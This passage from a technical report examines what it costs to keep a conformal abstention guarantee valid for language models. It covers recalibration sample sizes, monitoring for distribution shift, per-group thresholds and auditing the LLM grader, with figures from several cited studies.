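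Some of this uncertainty applies to the results from Lee and colleagues. GPT-5.4-nano approved or disapproved answers in their question-answering tests, and it agreed with human graders on 91.7% of a sample of answers to Natural Questions. The remaining 8.3% is nearly as large as the 10% target, so it matters whether the model mostly approved wrong answers or disapproved correct ones.

### What it costs to keep a guarantee current

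These failures have sensible remedies, but each needs graded data from the new population. Defenders of conformal abstention can argue that the failures come from poor maintenance, and that an operator can recalibrate on recent questions, monitor the system continuously and state which population the guarantee covers. Kotte recommends checking whether a target is achievable on the new questions before using a threshold on them. Saeed and colleagues calibrate a new threshold whenever a batch of graded questions arrives from a new source.

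For a 10% limit at 90% confidence, recalibration requires at least 22 accepted answers without a mistake. At the 15% coverage shown for the harder set in the first table, the operator would need about 145 recent questions to get 22 accepted answers. Repeated recalibration requires more data because every attempt is another chance to choose a bad threshold. To keep 90% confidence over twelve monthly recalibrations, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to 46 accepted answers each time, or 552 a year.

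Monitoring needs more data than a single check, as the 212 clean answers in Kotte's field-extraction test illustrate. Monitoring also takes time to detect a problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human grades with many from a language model. In one test, the researchers began adding questions that the monitored model couldn't answer at step 200, and its error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 using human grades alone.

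Some changes can be detected without grades. Saeed and colleagues compared how often a model chose each option in its latest 50 decisions with how often it had done so before. This caught 95% to 99% of the changes in answer frequency that their other detectors missed. But the test works only with a fixed list of answers, and the operator can't learn the new error rate from an alarm.

Stating the population takes no extra work if one broad description is enough. Separate guarantees for several groups, such as the 42 topics in AA-Omniscience, need graded data from each group and can reduce coverage. Salem and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group when they tested Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions. Neither model exceeded any group's limit in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold.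 On a harder exam, Qwen abstained on every question, and Llama still went slightly over the limit in its worst group.

The statement should also name the grader. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting both the grader used for calibration and the one used for evaluation. Checking the grader also takes expert time. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the released answers the grader passed are wrong, experts would have to examine 299 of those answers, chosen at random, and find no mistakes.
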